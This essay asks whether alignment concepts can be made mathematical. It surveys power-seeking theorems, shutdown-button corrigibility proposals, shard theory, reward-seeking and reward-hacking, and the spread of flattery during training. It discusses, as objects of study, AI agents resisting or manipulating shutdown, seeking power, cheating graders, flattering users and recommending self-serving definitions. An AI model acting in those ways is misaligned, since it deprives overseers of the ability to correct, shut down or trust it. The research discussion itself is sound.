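The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, was one of the first organizations to work on alignment. The word "deconfusion" comes from MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), written largely in the voice of its director, Nate Soares. He explained the term using his childhood thoughts about infinity. If 8 plus infinity is infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that 8 equals 0. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this.

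Georg Cantor later gave mathematicians a definition that removes the puzzle. Two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on pair off with 9, 10, 11 and so on, so adding eight numbers to an infinite list doesn't make it larger. Subtracting one infinite collection from another of the same size has no single answer, because removing all the numbers from 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves nothing, while removing only those above 8 leaves eight. A student can learn this in an afternoon without being as clever as Cantor.

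Soares wanted the same clarity about what it means to aim an AI at a goal. A program that plays Go reasons only about a board, so it seems unlikely to take over the world, however fast its computer is. A more dangerous system would reason about the real world. But Soares couldn't say exactly why a hunter-gatherer who mistakenly thinks the forest is full of spirits is reasoning about the real world and a Go program isn't. He thought developers could build powerful AI without answering such questions, just as evolution produced humans without understanding anything. But humans invented birth control even though evolution selected them for having descendants, and an AI built without that understanding might likewise not pursue the goal its developers intended.

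Some of MIRI's historical examples favor formalization. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey his intuitions about electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Such examples are famous successes, though, so they are a poor guide to how often formalization succeeds. Another of MIRI's examples shows progress made mostly in prose. Soares wrote that in 1998 people often dismissed worries about AI by saying that someone could just unplug it. By 2018 they could read a careful treatment of such objections in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is nearly all prose.

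One of MIRI's formal successes concerns probability. People say that an unproved conjecture is "probably true", but in standard probability theory anything that follows from the axioms already has a probability of one. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a program that sets prices for bets on unproved statements, so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They proved that such a program exists and that it often learns to price statements correctly long before anyone proves them. The program is far too slow to use, and MIRI called the result a hint about how reasoning might work. Soares acknowledged that, for now, people had to judge this kind of progress mostly by abstract argument.

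### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether intelligence can have an exact theory. He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Biologists rely on fitness just as heavily, but they can't write down a simple equation for a fox's fitness, because it depends on the fox's whole body and its environment. For example, a thick coat that helps in snow would hurt in a desert.

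Ngo thought that intelligence was more like fitness. He called the opposite attitude "realism about rationality" and associated it with several beliefs common among MIRI's supporters, including the belief that there is one ideal theory of how to make decisions. He was optimistic about using mathematics to describe most things, but less so about intelligence, because human brains and neural networks, the only good examples anyone has, are both messy.

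The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that biologists do study fitness mathematically. They define it as an expected number of descendants and prove results about how it changes populations. She also argued that we don't expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but we do expect a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents. The human brain, like Africa, is one particular case, while a theory of intelligence would cover all possible minds.

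Someone objected to Kosoy that intelligence may have no simple best version, because algorithms get more complicated as they get better. For example, the method students learn for multiplying matrices with n rows takes about n³ steps, while a more complicated one takes about n^2.8. For a thousand rows, the first takes roughly a billion steps and the second 250 million. Even faster methods are harder still to describe. Kosoy answered that even then a theory could explain how much complexity each gain in performance requires.

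Ngo and Kosoy are both right, because they mean different things by a theory of fitness. Haldane calculated from how fast dark moths spread how large their advantage must have been, but he could not have derived it from the color of their wings. A mathematical theory of intelligence might similarly contain theorems that hold for every capable agent and still not predict what a particular neural network will do without measurements of that network.

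There are now some theorems of this general kind. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) asks what a system must contain if it performs well, however its developers built it. A 1970 result held that anything that successfully controls a system must contain a model of it. But the "model" could be trivial, since on an easy task a machine can succeed by always doing the same thing. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result for agents that can see the whole state of their environment. If such an agent does well enough at every goal in a rich set of multi-step tasks, one can recover a good estimate of how the environment works from the agent's choices alone.

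The proof relies on a kind of bet. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30 percent of the time. We let the agent choose whether to aim for the door opening at most k times in 100 pulls or more than k times. A competent agent will aim for more than k when k is small and switch to at most k when k is around 30. The switching point shows that the agent has, in some form, the information that the chance is 30 percent. This is a discovery about capable agents in general, and it supports Kosoy's position, but it does not show what the agent wants.

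Ngo later decided that he had confused the question of how lawlike the best description of intelligence will be with the question of whether "perfect" intelligence means anything. Fitness, for example, is a sensible concept, but nobody can make sense of a perfectly fit organism. He thought MIRI had mostly studied perfect intelligence. Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, partly agreed but pointed out that its work on unproved statements was about reasoners with limited computing power.

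Demski also denied that the value of MIRI's research depended on the comparison. He thought rationality was probably closer to fitness, but argued that biologists before Darwin would have been wise to look for a theory that explained the similarities among animals, even if its central concept turned out to be imprecise.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that a theory of this kind would be much use. He thought theories too imprecise for exact predictions have rarely helped anyone build things. In his view, natural selection influenced medicine because it came with precise mathematics and a theory of genes, and the general insight would have achieved little without them. This seems too pessimistic. People can see without an equation that taking antibiotics needlessly favors resistant bacteria, and doctors routinely act on that reasoning.

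Shah also doubted that researchers would finish the theory soon enough to affect real AI systems. Demski largely agreed, but he thought the prospects without a theory were so poor that it was still worth trying to develop one. They therefore disagreed less about the nature of rationality than about how well people could make AI safe without understanding it, a question that a theorem about ideal reasoners would not settle.

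### Two traps

Adam Shimi, who moved to alignment from theoretical computer science, warned in 2021 against becoming attached to an ad hoc definition when formalizing a confused concept. A researcher gets tired of vague discussion, writes down a formula, and then studies the formula instead of the idea. Shimi had done this with "goal-directedness", the property of behaving as though one has goals. Another researcher, John Wentworth, pointed out that the definition did not capture the idea. He recommends working from at least three quite different uses of a concept and checking that a definition suits them all.

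The second trap is borrowing standards from mathematics. Mathematicians admire results that are elegant, general and technically deep. Shimi thought that accuracy matters more than elegance for deconfusion, and that simple tools such as graphs and probabilities are usually enough. He added that people trained in philosophy or social science may need the opposite advice, because they tend to formalize too little.

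A commenter replied that a fully clarified concept will, almost by definition, have a natural formalization. On this view, if you can't write a program that has the property you are talking about, you probably don't understand the property as well as you think. Shimi agreed that a completely clear concept should have a formal version, but said that people can often use a concept long before it is that clear.

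The reply is weaker than it sounds, because researchers can't use a claim that is true by definition to decide what to do next. Cell theory is clear, for example, but biologists would gain nothing by formalizing it. Using formalization as a test is better advice. Hale and colleagues did something similar when they drew diagrams of theories of behavior, and experts asked for changes to nearly all the diagrams they commented on.

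MIRI's defenders say it never wanted formalization for its own sake. In the comments on *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi 2021), Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that its researchers had tried to sketch how to align an AI and immediately ran into basic problems, such as how a system should reason about itself. They hoped to solve these quickly and return to the sketch. Bensinger gave Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect as an example of deconfusion rather than mere formalization. Shimi answered that Garrabrant, also of MIRI, had since questioned some of Pearl's assumptions, so even an excellent formal theory may not be the right one.

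### The theorem about power

Alignment researchers had long argued informally that most goals would give an AI a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from shutting it off. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proved a version of this claim.

The analysis used a standard model of decision-making with a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and the agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate determines how much less the agent values later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward on average.

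Suppose an agent can turn left into a state called "off", where it stays forever, or right into a hallway with three rooms, where it must pick one room and stay there. If it gives future rewards enough weight, only the reward in its final state matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to "off" and the three rooms in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the optimal policy turns right in the other 18.

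Turner and colleagues defined "most" reward functions without assuming that all rewards were equally likely. They took any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, and counted the rearrangements produced by relabeling states. Their theorem applies when relabeling states can turn the long-run outcomes that follow one choice into part of the set that follows another. If the agent cares enough about the future, at least as many rearrangements then favor the choice with more outcomes as favor the other one.

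They also defined power, roughly as how well an optimal agent does from a given state, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent gets 0.5 on average from "off". In the hallway it can choose the best of three rooms, so it gets 0.75 on average. The agent therefore has more power in the hallway, and it goes there under most reward functions.

The proof is correct, but its assumptions are strong. Real AI systems don't observe the whole state of the world, and training seldom produces an optimal policy, as the paper acknowledged. Developers also choose rewards deliberately, so if they reward an agent for turning off when asked, it doesn't matter that most rearrangements of that reward would have made it stay on. Turner pointed out that the result also depends on attaching rewards to states. If rewards can instead depend on the agent's whole history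 of actions, staying on need not have any general advantage.

In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and showed that the same counting works for any decision procedure that can be redirected toward different outcomes by changing its parameters. The following year Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that trained agents may seek power too. They assumed that training leaves an agent with a random goal from among those that fit the rewards it received, which is an assumption that has to be tested empirically. Under that assumption, they found that the agent would tend to avoid shutdown in new situations.

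Philosophers have questioned how much follows from such results. Dmitri Gallow gave an imaginary agent random desires and used decision theory to work out what it would tend to do. He found that it would favor choices that kept more options open, left less to chance and preserved its desires, but he found no general tendency toward the other strategies on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the power-seeking theorems do not show that AI would seek the kind of power that would disempower humanity.

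Turner himself came to think that theorems about optimal policies reveal little about the policies training produces. He wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper, though he still stood by the 2022 results. The case is a little like that of the handicap principle, where a correct model made a claim it did not establish seem more credible, but Turner criticized his own work within a few years. The formal version also helped his critics, who could list its assumptions and object to each one, which is much harder to do with the sentence "most goals favor power".

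### A machine that accepts correction

A system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it and doesn't stop them from changing it or shutting it down. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to formalize this idea in *Corrigibility* (2015). They imagined an agent with one utility function (a numerical measure of its preferences) for ordinary work, another for shutting down, and a shutdown button that determines which one applies.

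The simplest version doesn't work. If the agent expects 10 units of utility from working and 1 from shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it expects 20 from shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself. Armstrong had proposed an ingenious solution called utility indifference, which pays the agent compensation for the difference. Let P be the probability that someone presses the button, N what the agent expects from working if nobody does, and S what it expects from shutting down if somebody does. With compensation of N − S, its total expected utility is

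(1 − P) × N + P × (S + N − S) = N

P has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

The agent now plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so it won't spend anything to keep the button working. It would sell the button's copper wire for a cent if it could. It also has no reason to make sure that any machine it builds obeys the button.

This version has another flaw, which Soares and colleagues called managing the news. Suppose a factory makes 20 paperclips on good days and none on bad days, and half of all days are good, so N is 10. If the agent arranges for its operators to press the button on every bad day, the only days without a press are good ones, and N becomes 20. The agent would therefore spend resources on this arrangement, although it produces no extra paperclips. One can avoid this flaw by having the agent calculate what would happen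 if something blocked the button's signal, but the agent would still sell the wire. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was open.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that the difficulty is general. His theorems show that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more. One of the conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

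Thornley proposed dropping that condition. His agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would prefer a short run with two coins to a short run with one, but have no preference between either of these and a long run with five. This lack of preference is different from indifference. If the agent valued the long run exactly as much as each short run, it would have to value the two short runs equally, but it prefers the one with two coins.

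Thornley and colleagues also trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, reducing an agent's reward whenever it kept choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to vary the length roughly at random and to collect coins effectively whichever length they chose. The experiments were very small, and lacking a preference about length does not by itself guarantee that an agent will leave the button alone when outcomes are uncertain. Thornley adds further conditions to address this.

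In 2025 Nayebi gave an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their ability to switch it off, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing its task. He proved that in a simplified game such an agent defers as it should. He also proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent that has been tampered with will ever violate these priorities, although it is possible to check whether it will do so within a limited period. In 2026 he described the larger aim as a "natural science of autonomous intelligence".

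This record is better than the one for power, because researchers learned something useful from each failure. They could see from the equation for utility indifference that P dropped out, and from Thornley's theorems which assumption to give up. But most of the results are about a shutdown button. In 2017 Paul Christiano described a corrigible AI more broadly, as one that helps people notice its mistakes and stay in control, and there is no generally accepted formal version of that description. An agent could leave the button alone and still mislead the person deciding whether to press it, which is presumably why Nayebi added honesty to his list.

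### Shard theory and the mathematics of training

In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, which is stated almost entirely in words. They thought that training by reward produces many separate influences on behavior, called shards, which become active in particular situations. When a baby happens to taste juice, its brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the juice, so later it reaches for juice when it sees some. Other experiences produce a shard for pleasing its parents. This process does not make the child want reward itself, just as most adults do not want to spend their lives with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centers.

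Shard theory has led to some experiments. In 2023 Turner and collaborators studied a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, as one would expect if the network had a shard for each. The researchers found the parts of the network that tracked the cheese and could send the mouse elsewhere by editing those parts. These results fit shard theory, but they would also fit the vaguer idea that the network had learned several habits.

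Ngo has complained that shard theory is not really a theory. The complaint is understandable, because nobody has given a rule for counting shards or for predicting which of two conflicting shards will win, so it is hard to say what would refute the theory. But it goes slightly too far, because people can draw some consequences from shard theory by judgment, as they do from any informal theory. Still, shard theory is neither well confirmed nor old, so it is not yet a serious candidate for a final informal theory.

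Researchers have started to express similar ideas mathematically. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that poor language for describing LLMs is holding back alignment science. He suggests talking about "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that influence its behavior and that training can strengthen or weaken. One example, taken from Turner, is a pattern that makes a robot grab trash when it sees trash in front of it.

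Reward-seeking especially worries researchers. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people keep confusing it with reward-hacking, and clears up the confusion with two definitions and four examples, without equations. A reward-hacking system earns a high score by doing something its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking system thinks about what would score well and acts accordingly. An AI that learned to steer a boat in circles to collect points, in a racing game it was supposed to win, was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A model is reward-seeking without reward-hacking if it considers cheating on a programming test, decides that a grader would probably notice, and does the work properly.

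*Physics of RL* uses equations to ask when reward-seeking will spread. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempts more common. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts involve thinking about reward, and that these score r on average while the rest score h. In a simplified form of the model,

dp/dt = a × p(1 − p)(r − h)

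where a is a constant. Reward-seeking grows when it scores better. But r and h also change as the model improves at each approach, and practice in one environment can help in others. If the learning that carries over simply adds up, then training on n environments multiplies the speed of learning by

1 + (n − 1)c

where c is the fraction that carries over from one environment to another. Suppose c is 0.1 for reward-seeking and 0.01 for habits suited to one environment. With 101 environments, the model learns reward-seeking 11 times as fast as it would with one, and the local habits only twice as fast. More varied training can therefore favor reward-seeking even if it is rare at the start.

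Probably no one would have made this prediction so definitely without the model, but the prediction depends on what c really is. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that attempts fall neatly into two kinds. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The equations describe how any widely useful skill spreads, so the case for worrying about reward-seeking in particular still rests on an informal argument.

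Researchers have also borrowed an equation from evolutionary biology, which bears directly on Ngo's comparison. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, published by George Price in 1970, to track traits that spread during training although the reward does not target them. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's answers flatter the user, and that these score 0.8 on average while the others score 0.5. The average score is 0.56. If each kind of answer became more common in proportion to its score, the share of flattering answers would change by

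0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.5)/0.56 = 0.086

which brings it to about 29 percent. Nobody has to know why flattery scores well, just as Haldane did not have to know why dark moths survived. Real training is more complicated, and the Price equation has a second term for changes that do not come from selection. It is also a form of accounting, true of any population by algebra, so it can't predict next month's flattery unless someone knows how the scores will change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* itself calls it an accounting mechanism.

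The most ambitious work of this kind so far is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They observe that qualitative arguments dominate this subject and hope that measurements will give people a common way to test those arguments. They checked the framework on several training setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, as the simpler model suggested.

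Evidence about reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of training and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in so many ways that the second result does not refute the first, but a good theory of training should explain why the results differ. It is too soon to know whether the theory from van der Weij and colleagues can, since it was published only in December 2026.

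### A physics of deep learning

Some researchers hope for a general mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call this theory "learning mechanics" and want it to resemble physics. They write that every mechanics is a quantitative science and that this one will be too. They hope its uses will include a rigorous foundation for AI safety.

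Simon and colleagues have good reason for optimism. Researchers know the exact rule by which a network changes during training and can record every number in it, whereas Kelvin had to guess what the inside of the Earth was like. But a network contains very many numbers, and they all affect one another, so Simon and colleagues look for simplified cases that they can solve, and for totals and averages that follow simple laws.

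The smallest such case has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by both. Suppose the right answer is m times the input. If the weights start out equal and training reduces the squared error in small steps, their product w changes at the rate

dw/dt = 2w(m − w)

up to a constant that sets the speed. So w grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off at m. If w starts at 0.001, it gets halfway to its target after about 3.5 units of time when m is 1, and after about 1.9 when m is 2. Larger networks of this kind likewise learn the strongest patterns in their data first, in fairly distinct stages. This is a simple explanation of something researchers often see in practice, that performance stays flat for a while and then improves suddenly.

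*Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues, finds some theory of deep learning more plausible than a broad or useful one. The main practical success so far is rules for adjusting a small network's settings, such as the size of each training step, so that they also work for a large network. The reviewer thinks engineers could have found these rules by experiment or with a much simpler argument, and reports that engineers who work on large language models have not found the theory useful. Most of the research has explained things people already knew. Simon and colleagues reply to a similar objection that deep learning's success is recent and that few people have worked on the theory.

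Earlier theories of learning also had plenty of mathematics. They often explained why a model works on new data by showing that it was too inflexible to memorize its training examples. In 2016 researchers found that ordinary neural networks can memorize examples with completely random labels, so inflexibility could not be why they work on new data. According to *thoughts on learning mechanics*, theorists from computer science have perhaps emphasized formal proof too much and less rigorous models that explain real data too little, which is much like Shimi's second trap.

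In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, one reader argues that the theory's trouble with language models suggests that much of what needs explaining is in the data. The network learns from text that people wrote, and no equation for how its weights change describes what that text is about. The reviewer answers that nobody has shown a theory of data would be more useful.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, to biology. According to the review, they also compare tests of a model's behavior to psychology. If the comparison is right, success in learning mechanics would not imply that every alignment concept will get equations, just as physics did not replace cell theory. Learning mechanics also does not aim to identify what any particular network has learned, which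 is what someone deciding whether a model is safe to release would most like to know.

### Proofs and definitions

AI systems can now prove hard theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This removes one obstacle to formal work on alignment, but probably not the main one. None of the setbacks described here came from an invalid proof. Turner's theorem was correct, but people came to doubt that optimal policies resemble trained ones. The algebra of utility indifference was also correct, but the agent it described would still sell the wire. An open problem in mathematics usually comes with definitions that everyone accepts, whereas researchers working on corrigibility still have to decide what to prove.

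AI makes it easier to reject bad definitions. Researchers can list what they want from a corrigible agent and ask an AI system to prove that nothing satisfies the whole list, or to find a case where a proposed definition leads to something absurd. The calculation that exposes the "managing the news" flaw is short, and a current AI system could plausibly find such a flaw in minutes. AI also makes it easier to try out a model by simulation. For example, an AI system wrote the simulation code for *Physics of RL*.

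Choosing among the remaining definitions is harder to delegate to AI. In Carnap's terms, a proof can show that an explication is exact and help show that it is fruitful, but someone still has to judge whether it is similar enough to the original idea. AI systems can offer judgments about this, and may become good at it, but a proof checker can't confirm them. People would also be relying on AI to decide what it means for AI to accept correction, and a system that was not corrigible might have a reason to recommend a definition that suits it.

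Being able to prove things quickly could also make Shimi's first trap worse. Proving something interesting about an ad hoc definition used to take months, which gave people time to notice that the definition was the wrong one. Chemists have at least thirty indices of aromaticity but don't agree on what aromaticity is. Alignment researchers could soon have thirty definitions of corrigibility, each with its own theorems.
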